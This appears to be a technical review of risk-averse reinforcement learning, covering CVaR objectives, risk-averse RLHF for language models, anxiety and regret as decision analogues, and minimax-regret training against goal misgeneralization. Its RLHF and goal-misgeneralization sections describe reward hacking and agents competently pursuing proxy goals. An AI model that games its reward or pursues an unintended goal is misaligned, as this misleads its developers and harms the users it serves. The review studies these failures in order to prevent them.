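$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(G) = \max_{\eta}\Bigl\{\eta - \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\bigl[\max(\eta - G,\,0)\bigr]\Bigr\}$$

The best $\eta$ is the highest return within the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. With $\alpha = 5\%$, the bold policy's worst 5% consists of the 2% of episodes that return −50 and another 3% that return 10. Their average is $(0.02 \times -50 + 0.03 \times 10)/0.05 = -14$, so the cautious policy has a much higher CVaR. CVaR does not depend on differences among the other 95% of outcomes, or on how returns are spread within the worst 5%, as long as their average stays the same.

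*On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* (Hau, Delage and colleagues, 2023) gives an equivalent way to calculate CVaR. An imaginary adversary changes the probabilities to make the mean as low as possible, but cannot multiply any of them by more than $1/\alpha$. When $\alpha$ is 5% the limit is 20, so the adversary raises the chance of disaster from 2% to 40%, and the mean is again $0.4 \times -50 + 0.6 \times 10 = -14$. An agent that maximises CVaR at this level therefore acts as though disasters were up to 20 times as likely as they are.

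### A disaster too rare to sample

Suppose the bold policy's disaster carries a penalty of 5,000 instead of 50 but happens only once in 10,000 episodes. The table gives the bold policy's scores in both cases. The cautious policy scores 8 throughout.

| Criterion | −50, chance 2% | −5,000, chance 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8.8 | 9.5 |
| Worst case | −50 | −5,000 |
| Variance penalty, $\lambda = 0.02$ | 7.4 | −40.7 |
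| Exponential utility, $\beta = 0.02$ | 7.7 | about −4,540 |
| CVaR at 5% | −14 | −0.02 |

The cautious policy still has the higher CVaR, but by a much smaller margin than before. Disasters now make up only one in 500 of the worst 5% of the bold policy's outcomes, and the rest all return 10. If the usual return rose from 10 to 19, the bold policy's CVaR would be about 9 and the agent would choose it. In the first case, the usual return would have to exceed about 47 for the agent to choose the bold policy.

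CVaR therefore lets enough reward offset the risk of disaster, as a fear penalty does, whenever the probability of disaster is less than $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is no larger than that probability, the worst share of outcomes contains only disasters, and no reward for success can make up for them. For the one-in-10,000 disaster, $\alpha$ would have to be 0.01% or less.

An agent has to estimate these true scores from experience. The chance that 1,000 bold episodes contain no disaster is $0.9999^{1000}$, or about 90%. In such a batch every bold episode returns 10, so the average of the worst 5% is also 10. About nine batches in ten therefore favour the bold policy by any of the five criteria. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one disaster, the agent would have to play the bold policy about 30,000 times. Risk aversion determines how much weight an agent gives to a disaster in its data, but it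 doesn't provide the first example.

### Learning from the worst episodes

A policy-gradient method plays a batch of episodes and then adjusts the policy's parameters $\theta$ to make some actions more likely and others less likely. Greenberg, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard version for CVaR. Out of $N$ episodes with returns $R_i$, the agent finds the return $\hat q$ at the edge of the worst share and moves $\theta$ in the direction

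$$\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i:\,R_i \le \hat q} (R_i - \hat q)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t} \mid s_{i,t})$$

The factor $R_i - \hat q$ is never positive, so each update makes the actions in the worst episodes less likely and has no direct effect on the rest. This can go wrong when disasters are rare. Suppose the agent follows the cautious policy in 3% of its episodes. In a batch without a disaster, those episodes have the lowest returns, so the update discourages caution. Only a batch with a disaster produces an update that strongly favours caution.

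The other main approach, distributional reinforcement learning, estimates the distribution of each action's returns instead of their mean. One version stores 100 quantiles, the lowest of which is an estimate of the return that only 0.5% of outcomes fall below. Each return above that estimate raises it by a small step, and each return below it lowers it by a step 199 times as large, so the steps balance at the 0.5% level. The agent averages the five lowest quantiles to find the 5% CVaR. For the original bold policy, these settle at −50, −50, 10, 10 and 10, which average −14.

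For the one-in-10,000 disaster, however, all 100 quantiles settle at 10. More data wouldn't help, because the disaster is too rare to affect even the lowest quantile.

Both approaches also waste most of their data. With a batch of 400 episodes and $\alpha$ at 1%, the policy-gradient method learns only from the worst four. Greenberg and colleagues reduce the waste by making dangerous conditions more common in training and giving the episodes that contain them less weight. If a hazard normally appears in 20% of episodes and the simulator raises that to 80%, each episode with the hazard gets a quarter of its usual weight. This requires the designer to control the training conditions and know which ones might matter.

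### Blindness to success

A risk-averse learner can also fail to learn from a good policy it has found. Greenberg and colleagues call this *blindness to success*. They demonstrate it in the Guarded Maze, where reaching a target earns 16 points and each step loses 1 point, up to a total of 32. The short route passes through a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard takes an average of 32 points. The short route has the best mean return, but a longer route has the best 5% CVaR.

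The standard CVaR method never learned the long route. During training the agent took it in up to half of its episodes, but none of these were among the worst 5%, so the updates never used them. Usually, in all the worst episodes, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target and scored −32. Since these episodes had the same return, $R_i - \hat q$ was zero for each and the policy stopped changing. The fear-conditioned agents that hid in a safe corner failed in a similar way, but this agent had no fear signal.

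A larger batch doesn't help. If a share $\beta$ of episodes has the same lowest return and $\beta$ is greater than $\alpha$, the probability that the learner escapes within $n$ updates is at most

$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2}$$

For a million updates with 400 episodes each, $\beta = 25\%$ and $\alpha = 5\%$, that is less than one in ten million.

The remedy, an algorithm named CeSoR, starts by learning from all episodes and gradually narrows to those with the worst returns, while the simulator makes dangerous conditions more common. CeSoR learned the long route. With gradual narrowing alone, the agent learned the short route, and with only the extra dangerous conditions, it failed to learn from successful episodes.

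Greenberg and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 1% in a driving game where the agent had to follow an erratic car closely without hitting it. CeSoR reduced the average penalty in the worst 1% of episodes by 28% compared with the baselines, and it avoided the rare accidents of an agent trained on the mean. The standard CVaR method did worse than that agent even on CVaR, which it was designed to improve. In a third test, where the agent allocated servers to user requests, the standard method kept eight servers running at all times, while CeSoR kept five and added more when demand rose. Some of the apparent loss in performance from caution can therefore be due to a poor optimiser.

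### Risk over many steps

Q-learning can correct its estimates one step at a time because the mean return from a state is the average of the means from the states that follow. CVaR lacks this property. A popular workaround gives each state its own risk level. The adversary who changes the probabilities now acts at every step, and the risk level changes with each move. In *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025), the level at any point is the original $\alpha$ times the product of the adversary's multipliers so far.

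Hau and colleagues proved that this works for evaluating a fixed policy but can fail when the agent uses it to choose one. In their counterexample, $\alpha$ is 50% and the agent starts in one of two states with equal probability. In the first state, it can take 0 for certain or gamble, with a 40% chance of −50 and a 60% chance of 100. In the second, it receives 10. The worst half of its outcomes averages 0 if it takes the 0 and −14 if it gambles, so the best achievable CVaR is 0. The step-by-step calculation gives 4.

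The calculation goes wrong because it reverses the order of play. In the true problem, the agent commits to a policy and the adversary then picks the worst probabilities for it. In the step-by-step version, the adversary moves first and the agent picks the best reply. Here the adversary does best by raising the first state's probability to 60%, which makes gambling and taking the 0 equally good. An agent that then makes the wrong choice expects 4 and gets −14. Moving second never hurts the agent, so the error always makes the policy look safer than it is.

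A finer grid of risk levels doesn't remove the error. Hau and colleagues list several published algorithms that were claimed to be optimal but are not because of this error, and note that it also affects an application to planning the motion of automated vehicles. Methods that record the reward accumulated so far instead of a risk level do not have this problem.

Even a correct calculation does not determine when the agent should assess its risk. *Two steps to risk sensitivity* (Gagne and Dayan, 2021) compares three approaches. *Fixed* CVaR applies the same $\alpha$ at every state to all the returns still possible. *Precommitted* CVaR assesses risk once, at the start, and keeps to the plan. *Nested* CVaR applies $\alpha$ at each step to the risk-adjusted values of the next step.

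An agent using the fixed version can abandon its own plans. In one example, with $\alpha$ at 10%, the agent's first move earns 2 with probability 90% and otherwise leads to a second choice. There it can take a certain 0 or a gamble that pays 1 with probability 90% and −2 with probability 10%. At the start, the worst 10% of outcomes averages 0.7 with the gamble and 0 without it, so the agent plans to gamble. If it reaches the second choice, the worst 10% of the gamble's outcomes averages −2, so it takes the 0 instead, and checking the plan beforehand would not have shown this.

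The precommitted version keeps to its plan, which can mean taking more risk after bad luck. Gagne and Dayan simulated an agent that could walk to a goal worth 3 or quit with a penalty of 2, with a lava pit below that carried a penalty of 15. At an $\alpha$ of 18%, a precommitted agent that had slipped to the row just above the lava kept heading for the goal, although an agent that started there with the same $\alpha$ would have quit. In the plan made at the start, that row already belonged to the worst share of outcomes, and going on was the best way to raise that share's average. Gagne and Dayan computed this policy with a kind of calculation that Hau and colleagues later showed can fail, so it may not be exactly optimal.

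Nested CVaR is also consistent over time, but it can greatly exaggerate remote dangers. In a variant of the two-choice example, the agent accepted a certain loss of 4 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of losing 5. Gagne and Dayan (2021), in *Catastrophe, Compounding & Consistency in Choice*, show how this happens when each step carries a 5% chance of death. With $\alpha$ at 10%, death makes up half of the worst 10% of outcomes at every step, so the agent behaves as though the chance of death were 50%. A reward of 1 ten steps away has an expected value of about 0.6, but the nested agent values it at about 0.001. Dividing the same journey into more steps can therefore make the agent more timid.

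The ranking varies between tasks. Mahajan and Seymour cite early results from a balloon-pumping game in which, on a single trial, precommitted CVaR was the more cautious of the two. The same $\alpha$ can produce very different behaviour depending on the version and the task, so $\alpha$ alone is a poor guide to how careful an agent will be.

### Training language models on their worst answers

Developers often train a language model with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores each answer. The standard method maximises the average score, so many good answers can offset an occasional terrible one. A 2024 method, Risk-Averse RLHF, instead maximises the average score of the lowest-scoring fraction of answers to each prompt.

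In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained versions of a small model (70 million parameters) at several values of $\alpha$. The table shows how each version did on the worst 20% and the worst 80% of its answers. Higher scores are better for harmlessness and positive sentiment, and lower scores are better for toxicity.

| Share of answers in training | Harmlessness, worst 20% / 80% | Toxicity, worst 20% / 80% | Positive sentiment, worst 20% / 80% |
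|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 / −2.38 | 0.46 / 0.40 | 0.52 / 0.57 |
| Worst 90% | 5.57 / 8.74 | 0.29 / 0.09 | 0.29 / 0.89 |
| Worst 50% | 5.75 / 9.10 | 0.17 / 0.08 | 0.45 / 0.84 |
| Worst 10% | 8.48 / 9.14 | 0.11 / 0.09 | 0.66 / 0.79 |

Training on the worst 90%, which is close to ordinary RLHF, left a tail of bad answers that barely shows in the near-average figures. Training on the worst 10% cut toxicity in that tail by almost two thirds without worsening the broader average. For sentiment, near-average training scored highest across the worst 80% of answers, so concentrating on the tail did lower the broader average. Near-average training also seems to have made the worst 20% more negative than before training, though the sentiment scores varied a great deal between runs.

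Liu and colleagues contribute a single model with an adjustable $\alpha$. On the worst 20% of answers, it scored 8.54 for harmlessness, against 8.58 for a model trained at exactly that level. An untrained model given the desired level of caution as a written instruction scored 0.98. The adjustment could help a developer who wants more caution in medical advice than in fiction, but anyone who controls it can also reduce the caution.

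The worst 20% of answers is a much broader group than catastrophic answers. The method also averages over prompts, so a rare type of prompt that reliably produces disastrous answers has little effect on the total. The scores themselves come from learned models. If the model that scores answers during training gives a harmful answer a high score, that answer isn't counted among the worst 20%, and training may make it more common. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the risk of reward hacking. Judgements from a separate language model supported their comparisons between methods, but they did no human evaluation.

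### Anxiety as attention to the worst outcomes

An agent can become averse to risk simply by learning more from distress than from joy, which Broekens's theory treats as negative and positive prediction errors. With equal learning rates, the agent's estimate for the original bold policy settles around the mean of 8.8. If the rate for negative errors is twice as high, the estimate settles around 7.65, and the agent prefers the cautious policy. Mahajan and Seymour describe an experiment in which people who were more averse to risk also learned faster from negative errors. Broekens and Baarslag simulated the opposite bias, in which agents calculated their errors as though they could control the outcomes of their actions. These agents had little fear and became persistent gamblers.

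CVaR is the strongest formal link to emotion, because researchers can fit the same objective to an animal, a person or a machine and describe each one's caution with a single number, $\alpha$. In *Two steps to risk sensitivity*, Gagne and Dayan fitted it to 792 people who had made 200 pairs of choices for small rewards. It described 40.2% of them better than a model based on the mean did, even after a penalty for its extra parameters, and many of those people had an $\alpha$ below 20%. The mean-based model had made them look like slow learners who stuck to their habits, but part of that persistence was reluctance to try an option they knew less about.

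Gagne and Dayan (2022) extended the approach to anxiety in *Peril, prudence and planning as risk, avoidance and worry*. According to Mahajan and Seymour, Gagne and Dayan's model links a low $\alpha$ to pathological avoidance, and links worry to planning that keeps replaying possible futures with the same emphasis on the worst. *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety* (Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues, 2017) gives independent support. As the title indicates, anxious people in the study were more averse to uncertain outcomes but no more averse to losses.

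The link has limits. The simpler model did as well or better for most of the 792 people, and the average improvement was small. The participants were volunteers, not patients, and their task was too simple to distinguish fixed, precommitted and nested CVaR. Gagne and Dayan designed tasks that could, but in 2021 had only simulated them. CVaR also describes only choices, so a low $\alpha$ does not show that a person, let alone a machine, feels anxious.

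Mahajan and Seymour describe a model of anxiety that offers another explanation for timid choices besides CVaR. In this model, the person expects to act badly later. An ordinary Q-learner values a state by its best action, so being beside a vase doesn't lower a cell's value as long as the robot can walk away. The pessimistic learner instead uses a weighted average of the best and worst actions' values. If those values are 1 and −1, and the worst action has a weight of 30%, the cell is worth only 0.4. The lower value then spreads to cells far from any vase, much as fear spreads in anxiety disorders.

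Experiments with mice show how hard it is to tell such explanations apart. Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, modelled 26 mice freely exploring an unfamiliar object. Twelve were brave, five intermediate and nine timid, and the timid mice only ever approached cautiously, keeping their tails behind them. A nested CVaR model fitted the timid animals with a lower $\alpha$ and a stronger expectation of predators. But a risk-neutral model in which only the expectations varied fitted all 26 equally well, whereas varying $\alpha$ alone did not. This ambiguity is to be expected because maximising CVaR amounts to acting as though bad outcomes were more likely than they are.

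An agent's designer can choose whether its caution comes from pessimistic beliefs or a fixed $\alpha$, and the choice affects how long the caution lasts. Experience doesn't change a fixed $\alpha$, but in Shen and Dayan's model every visit without a predator weakens the expectation of danger, so even the most timid mouse should eventually grow confident. An agent whose caution comes only from pessimistic beliefs will therefore lose it over a long safe period, even if the danger remains but is too rare to have appeared.

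## Regret as an emotion, a measure and an objective

A risk-averse agent judges a choice by the bad outcomes it can lead to. Regret also depends on what the agent's other options would have led to. Researchers use the word for an emotion, for a score that grades learning algorithms, and for an objective that guides a choice or a training process. Only the first is clearly an emotion analogue, but the best evidence that regret makes agents safer is for the objective, and it comes from experiments on agents that learn the wrong goal.

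### Comparing an outcome with the one forgone

In *Regret*, Zeelenberg (2024) describes the emotion as an unpleasant experience that focuses attention on what one did wrong and how one could have avoided it. Broekens treats disappointment as a correction to an earlier hope, so it can arise when there was no choice to make, whereas regret requires an alternative that one could have chosen.

*A TDRL Model for the Emotion of Regret* (Broekens and Dai, 2019) extends the temporal difference theory of emotion to regret. In their model, an agent regrets an action when new evidence makes another action look better in hindsight. The size of the regret is the difference between the two actions' values after the agent updates on that evidence.

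Suppose the cleaning robot at cell B values the slippery step at 0.8 and the dry detour at about 0.77. It takes the slippery step and breaks the vase, which produces an error of −1.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for the step falls to 0.62. The detour's estimate is now higher by about 0.15, and this difference is the robot's regret. If a wall had blocked the detour, the same accident would have caused distress but no regret.

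The robot will take the detour next time, but because of the ordinary update to its estimate rather than the regret.

Regret can change behaviour if it makes an agent learn from outcomes it did not experience. *Learning From 'What Might Have Been'*, by Petrova, Gross and Gerstenberg, models people who learn this way. A "counterfactual weight" sets how strongly they revise their beliefs about the option they did not choose. The hypothesis is that regret hinders decisions early in learning, when people have little information, and helps later. A robot that has never tried the detour is at that early stage, since it can only guess what it missed.

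An agent can also anticipate regret before it chooses. In 1982 David Bell, and separately Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, proposed that people do this. In a simple version of their regret theory, an action that pays $x$, when the best available action would have paid $y$, has the value

$$x - k\,g(y-x)$$

where $k$ is the weight on regret and $g$ turns the shortfall into a penalty. The shape of $g$ is crucial. If the penalty is proportional to the shortfall, the value is $(1+k)x - ky$. Since $y$ doesn't depend on which action the agent takes, the actions keep their original order and regret changes nothing, however large $k$ is.

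Regret alters choices when the penalty for it grows faster than the shortfall, so one large regret is worse than several small ones. Regret theory can then explain why the same person buys both insurance and lottery tickets, since either purchase avoids the risk of a large regret, whether from the house burning down uninsured or from the person's usual numbers coming up without a ticket. An agent built this way has a real analogue of regret in its decision rule, but that analogue can favour gambling as well as caution.

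### A score for learning algorithms

In the theory of learning algorithms, *cumulative regret* is the total reward an agent has lost by not taking the best action from the start. If the best action earns $\mu^*$ on average and the action taken on trial $t$ earns $\mu_{a_t}$, the regret after $T$ trials is

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl(\mu^* - \mu_{a_t}\bigr)$$

Theorists look for algorithms whose regret grows more slowly than $T$, because the average loss per trial then shrinks towards zero. The agent isn't given $\mu^*$ and doesn't need to calculate its regret, which is a measure used by researchers and shares only its name with the emotion.

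An agent can have zero regret and still do a lot of damage. If the robot takes the slippery step on each of 1,000 visits to cell B, it breaks about 100 vases, but its cumulative regret is zero because that step has the highest average return. A robot that takes the detour every time breaks none and accumulates a regret of about 26.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) object more broadly, in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, that comparing an agent with the best achievable result can't distinguish a mediocre result from a disaster. Suppose the world would be worth 50 with no agent. One agent could raise that to 100 but raises it only to 60. Another could raise it to 55 at most but instead reduces it to 15. Both have a regret of 40, although the first increased the world's value and the second destroyed most of it.

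They propose two other reference points. The *baseline value* $V^{\emptyset}$ is the expected return if nobody deploys the agent. The *orthogonal value* $V^{\perp}$ is the expected return of a course of events unrelated to what people want, such as a city in the game Minecraft with every block replaced at random. Performance $V$ is catastrophic to degree $\eta$, a number between 0 and 1, if

$$V \le \eta V^{\perp} + (1-\eta) V^{\emptyset}$$

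With a baseline of 50 and an orthogonal value of 0, the agent that leaves the world at 15 is catastrophic to degree 0.7, while the agent that leaves it at 60 is not catastrophic to any degree. The definition also allows for small harms. In an example from Marklund and colleagues, a robot knocks over a vase, and the resulting outcome is below the baseline but hardly a catastrophe.

### A rule that can choose the risk

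The statistician Leonard Savage discussed *minimax regret* in 1951 as a rule for choosing when the probabilities are unknown. For each possible situation $\theta$, the regret of a policy $\pi$ is its shortfall from the best policy for that situation:

$$G(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\theta) - V(\pi;\theta)$$

Here $V(\pi;\theta)$ is the expected return of $\pi$ in situation $\theta$. The rule selects the policy whose largest regret across all situations is smallest.

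Suppose a risky action gives a reward of 10 in good conditions and −8 in bad ones, a safe action always gives 0, and the agent can't tell which conditions hold.

| Action | Payoff, good conditions | Payoff, bad conditions | Regret, good conditions | Regret, bad conditions | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 10 | −8 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Safe | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

Suppose a risky action pays 10 in good conditions and −8 in bad ones, while a safe action always pays 0. Minimax regret picks the risky action, because its largest possible regret is 8, compared with 10 for the safe action. The worst-case criterion picks the safe action, because its worst payoff is 0 rather than −8. If the loss of 8 is a catastrophe, an agent that minimizes its largest regret accepts the chance of it. Because the rule ignores probabilities, the agent would do so even if bad conditions were 99% likely,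 when the risky action pays −7.82 on average.

An agent that can randomize does best under this rule by taking the risky action with probability 5/9, which makes its expected regret about 4.4 in either case.

If the possible loss were 11 instead of 8, the agent would choose the safe action. If the possible gain then rose to 12, it would choose the risky action again. As with a fear penalty, a large enough possible gain outweighs the possible loss.

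The choice also depends on which other actions are available, even ones the agent rejects. Suppose a third action has a payoff of −20 in good conditions and 5 in bad ones. Its largest regret is 30, so the agent won't take it. But the best payoff in bad conditions is now 5, which raises the risky action's largest regret to 13. The safe action's largest regret stays at 10, so the agent switches to the safe action.

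All of this assumes the agent can't see the conditions. If it could, it would take the risky action in good conditions and the safe one in bad conditions, with no regret and no chance of losing 8. The strongest results for minimax regret concern agents that can see which situation they are in. Even these agents may accept a risk that comes from chance within a situation. For example, the slippery step has the highest expected return at cell B, so a robot with no regret takes it.

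### Learning the wrong goal

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) defines *goal misgeneralization* as competent pursuit of an unintended goal on inputs outside the training distribution. This differs from ordinary failure on such inputs, where the agent stops acting competently.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a mouse that searches mazes for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner. A mouse that learns to go to the corner (a *proxy goal*) therefore earns almost as much reward as one that learns to go to the cheese (the *true goal*). When the cheese is elsewhere, the first mouse still runs efficiently to the corner.

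Each maze is a *level*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. It is *$C$-distinguishing* if some policy optimal for the proxy goal earns a true return more than $C$ below the best possible. A maze with cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, and most others are distinguishing.

A share $\alpha$ of training levels and a larger share $\beta$ of deployment levels are distinguishing. It is dangerous when $\alpha$ is near 0 and $\beta$ is near 1, because training then gives the agent almost no reason to prefer the true goal, but its performance in deployment depends on that preference.

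### Two theorems

Ordinary training aims for the highest average return over the training levels, and in practice it stops at a policy within some margin $\varepsilon$ of the best. Theorem 1 concerns rewards scaled so that the return lies between 0 and 1. If $\alpha \le \varepsilon$, there is a policy $\pi$ that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{train}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{train}}) - \varepsilon$$

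$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) < \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \beta C$$

where $\Lambda$ is a mixture of levels and $V$ is the expected true return on it. The proof constructs a policy that always pursues the proxy goal. That policy loses nothing on the non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on the others, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$. In deployment it loses more than $C$ on a share $\beta$ of the levels.

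For example, suppose the margin is 0.01, $C = 0.8$, and 0.5% of training levels and 90% of deployment levels are distinguishing. The policy loses at most 0.005 in training and more than 0.72 in deployment. The theorem shows that ordinary training could settle on such a policy, but whether it does depends on which goals the network learns most easily.

Theorem 2 concerns policies whose largest expected regret, over every possible mixture of levels, is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Every such policy satisfies

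$$V(\pi;\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) \ge \max_{\pi'} V(\pi';\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}) - \varepsilon$$

The maximum covers the deployment mixture, so the policy's regret there can't exceed its largest regret. Since the agent can see which level it is in, some policy is optimal on every level and has a largest regret of zero. Any policy whose largest regret is within $\varepsilon$ of that minimum therefore has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in deployment, or 0.01 in the example.

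The two theorems use the same margin for tasks of very different difficulty. A mouse can come within 0.01 of the best average by mastering only the common mazes, but to keep its largest regret below 0.01, it must do nearly as well as possible in every maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best on every mixture has a largest regret within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Keeping the largest regret near its minimum is therefore equivalent to performing well on every mixture, and most of the difficulty lies in finding a policy that does so.

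### An adversary that looks for mistakes

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced a training method based on this objective. An adversary chooses levels on which the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them to maximize its return as usual. As the agent improves, its regret on those levels falls and the adversary chooses others. For a mouse that ignores the cheese, regret is highest in mazes where the cheese is far from the corner, so the adversary keeps choosing those mazes until the mouse learns to go to the cheese.

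The method shares a function with the emotion as Zeelenberg describes it, because it concentrates practice on avoidable mistakes. But it uses regret to choose training material, and the agent doesn't calculate regret or try to avoid it, so this use of the word is mostly borrowed too.

An adversary that minimized the agent's return would choose impossible levels, where no agent can do well and there is nothing to learn. Regret is zero on those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a return-minimizing adversary and found that the mouse couldn't reach the cheese in about 80% of the mazes it stored, for most training mixtures. The agents did badly even in mazes with cheese in the corner.

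The regret-based training used two existing adversaries. *Robust prioritized level replay* (PLR) samples levels at random, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores the 4,096 with the highest estimates for training. If one level in 1,000 is distinguishing, a million samples contain about 1,000 of them, enough to make up a quarter of the stored levels. *ACCEL* also makes small changes to stored levels, such as moving a wall, so once it finds a rare level it can make more like it. In the main experiments, these edits couldn't turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one.

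Both adversaries need the best possible return on each level. The practical method estimates this as the highest return the agent has achieved on that level. For comparison, Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated the true best return with an exact search, which is feasible only in simple worlds.

### Three grid worlds

The experiments used mazes of 13 by 13 cells. The last column shows roughly how common distinguishing levels had to be before ordinary training, which samples levels at random, stopped producing agents that misgeneralize.

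| World | True goal | Proxy goal | Share needed by ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish that usually holds it | 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests, using one key for each | Collect keys | 10% |

In Keys and Chests, training levels usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was a sensible strategy. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that still collected every key wasted time. Separate measurements confirmed that the failing agents were competent, since they did well on ordinary levels and successfully pursued the proxy goals on the others.

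Regret-based training usually still worked when distinguishing levels made up a smaller share of the total. In Cheese in the Corner, every version worked when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some worked at even lower shares. ACCEL with the exact best return did well in all three worlds at every share above zero, down to one level in 100,000. PLR with the practical estimate was generally the least robust of the regret-based methods. Even after successful training, the mouse could fail to reach cheese in particular cells.

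Longer ordinary training was a poor substitute for regret-based methods. In Cheese on a Dish, agents given ordinary training for 1.5 billion steps still misgeneralized more at the lowest shares than agents trained with most regret-based methods for 200 million steps.

The adversary also needs access to levels that distinguish the goals. Regret-based training failed when the adversary could neither sample such levels nor create them through edits. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues allowed ACCEL to move the cheese anywhere, it succeeded even though none of the original training levels distinguished the goals.

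The Cheese on a Dish experiment made the proxy goal, the dish, unusually noticeable by giving the network the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. When the network received each position only once, all the methods resisted misgeneralization fairly well, even when distinguishing levels were rare. The 1% threshold therefore depends on how noticeable the proxy is, as well as on how common distinguishing levels are.

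Brown and Young found a similar effect of salience in 108 agents trained to reach coloured shapes in mazes. When an agent had to choose between two objects that it hadn't seen together in training, shape usually mattered more than colour. Goals from a first stage of training also persisted after a second stage with a different goal. Brown and Young did not test regret-based training, but this persistence suggests that an adversary should find the distinguishing levels before the agent settles on the proxy.

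### When the reward is wrong in rare situations

Regret-based training finds the cases where an agent earns less reward than it could. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward function reliably distinguishes levels, but acknowledge that in practice it may be wrong in these unusual cases.

When the reward itself is faulty, the search that exposes wrong goals in the agent can also amplify the fault. Suppose that in one room in 1,000, the reward function mistakenly gives the cleaning robot 10 points for breaking a vase. In ordinary training, the robot would seldom encounter this error. But a robot that leaves vases alone has a regret of about 10 in that room and almost none elsewhere, so the adversary will select the room repeatedly until the robot learns to break the vase.

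Minimizing regret doesn't protect a vase that the reward leaves out either, since a robot that breaks it to take the shortest path has zero regret.

### Estimating the best return

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical estimate did worse than ordinary training. Chests are scarce on the distinguishing levels, so the agent rarely earned a high return there by chance. Suppose the best possible return on such a level is 2.8, the agent's best so far is 1, and its average is 0.8. Its true regret is 2, but the estimate is 0.2. If the agent's best so far on an ordinary level is 2.5 and its average is 2, the estimate there is 0.5, so the adversary chooses the ordinary level. ACCEL then fills its store with edited copies of the wrong levels, which may be why it did worse than PLR here.

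*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews the weaknesses of several other estimators. PAIRED trains a second agent and uses its performance to approximate the best possible performance, but the approximation can be poor if the second agent doesn't learn. FARR trains a new policy for every situation it assesses, which takes a lot of computation.

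*Positive value loss*, another common estimate, averages how far the agent does better than expected and ignores the times it does worse. Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, point out that hard levels usually produce the opposite pattern. Their alternative looks for points in an episode where the agent's prospects were good before it wasted them. In a world without chance, and with accurate value estimates $V(s)$,

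$$\text{regret} \;\ge\; \max_{t}\Bigl[\gamma^t V(s_t) + \sum_{k=0}^{t-1}\gamma^k r_k\Bigr] - V(s_0)$$

Suppose an agent's expected return is 0.3 at the start of an episode. It finds a key, which raises the bracketed sum to 0.8, but then wanders off and fails. Some policy could have earned at least 0.8, so the agent's regret is at least 0.5. The full method averages such estimates over the whole episode. Mead and colleagues report that it outperformed existing estimates, and that combining it with a generator that builds each maze as the agent explores helped most in large environments.

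But if the learned values are too high, an impossible level can appear to have high regret. Mead and colleagues therefore score any level the agent has never solved as zero. This rule could be a serious drawback for correcting an agent's goals. A mouse that always runs to the corner may never reach cheese on the far side of the maze, so the adversary would discard the levels that most clearly reveal its mistake.

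Some researchers have stopped estimating regret. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) instead selects levels by *learnability*, favouring those the agent sometimes solves but hasn't mastered. A standard formula is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate, so the score peaks at a success rate of 50%. A level where a mouse reaches distant cheese 1% of the time scores about 0.01, against a maximum of 0.25, even though the mouse's regret on that level is close to its maximum. Learnability may work well for teaching skills, but it gives little weight to the levels that could correct an agent that has settled on a proxy goal.

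### Regret that no agent can remove

Theorem 2 also requires the agent to see which level it is in. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when it can't. In one example, two T-shaped mazes look identical to the agent, but the goal is on the left in one and on the right in the other. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, and choosing the wrong arm gives −1. The agent can only guess, which gives an average reward of 0, whereas the best policy for each maze gets 1, so the agent is left with an *irreducible* regret of 1.

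The maximum reward in the same experiment's ordinary mazes is 0.9, so regret on them can't exceed 0.9. The adversary therefore keeps choosing the T-mazes, even though the agent can learn nothing more from them, and the agent never gets enough practice to solve ordinary mazes. Beukman and colleagues call this *regret stagnation*.

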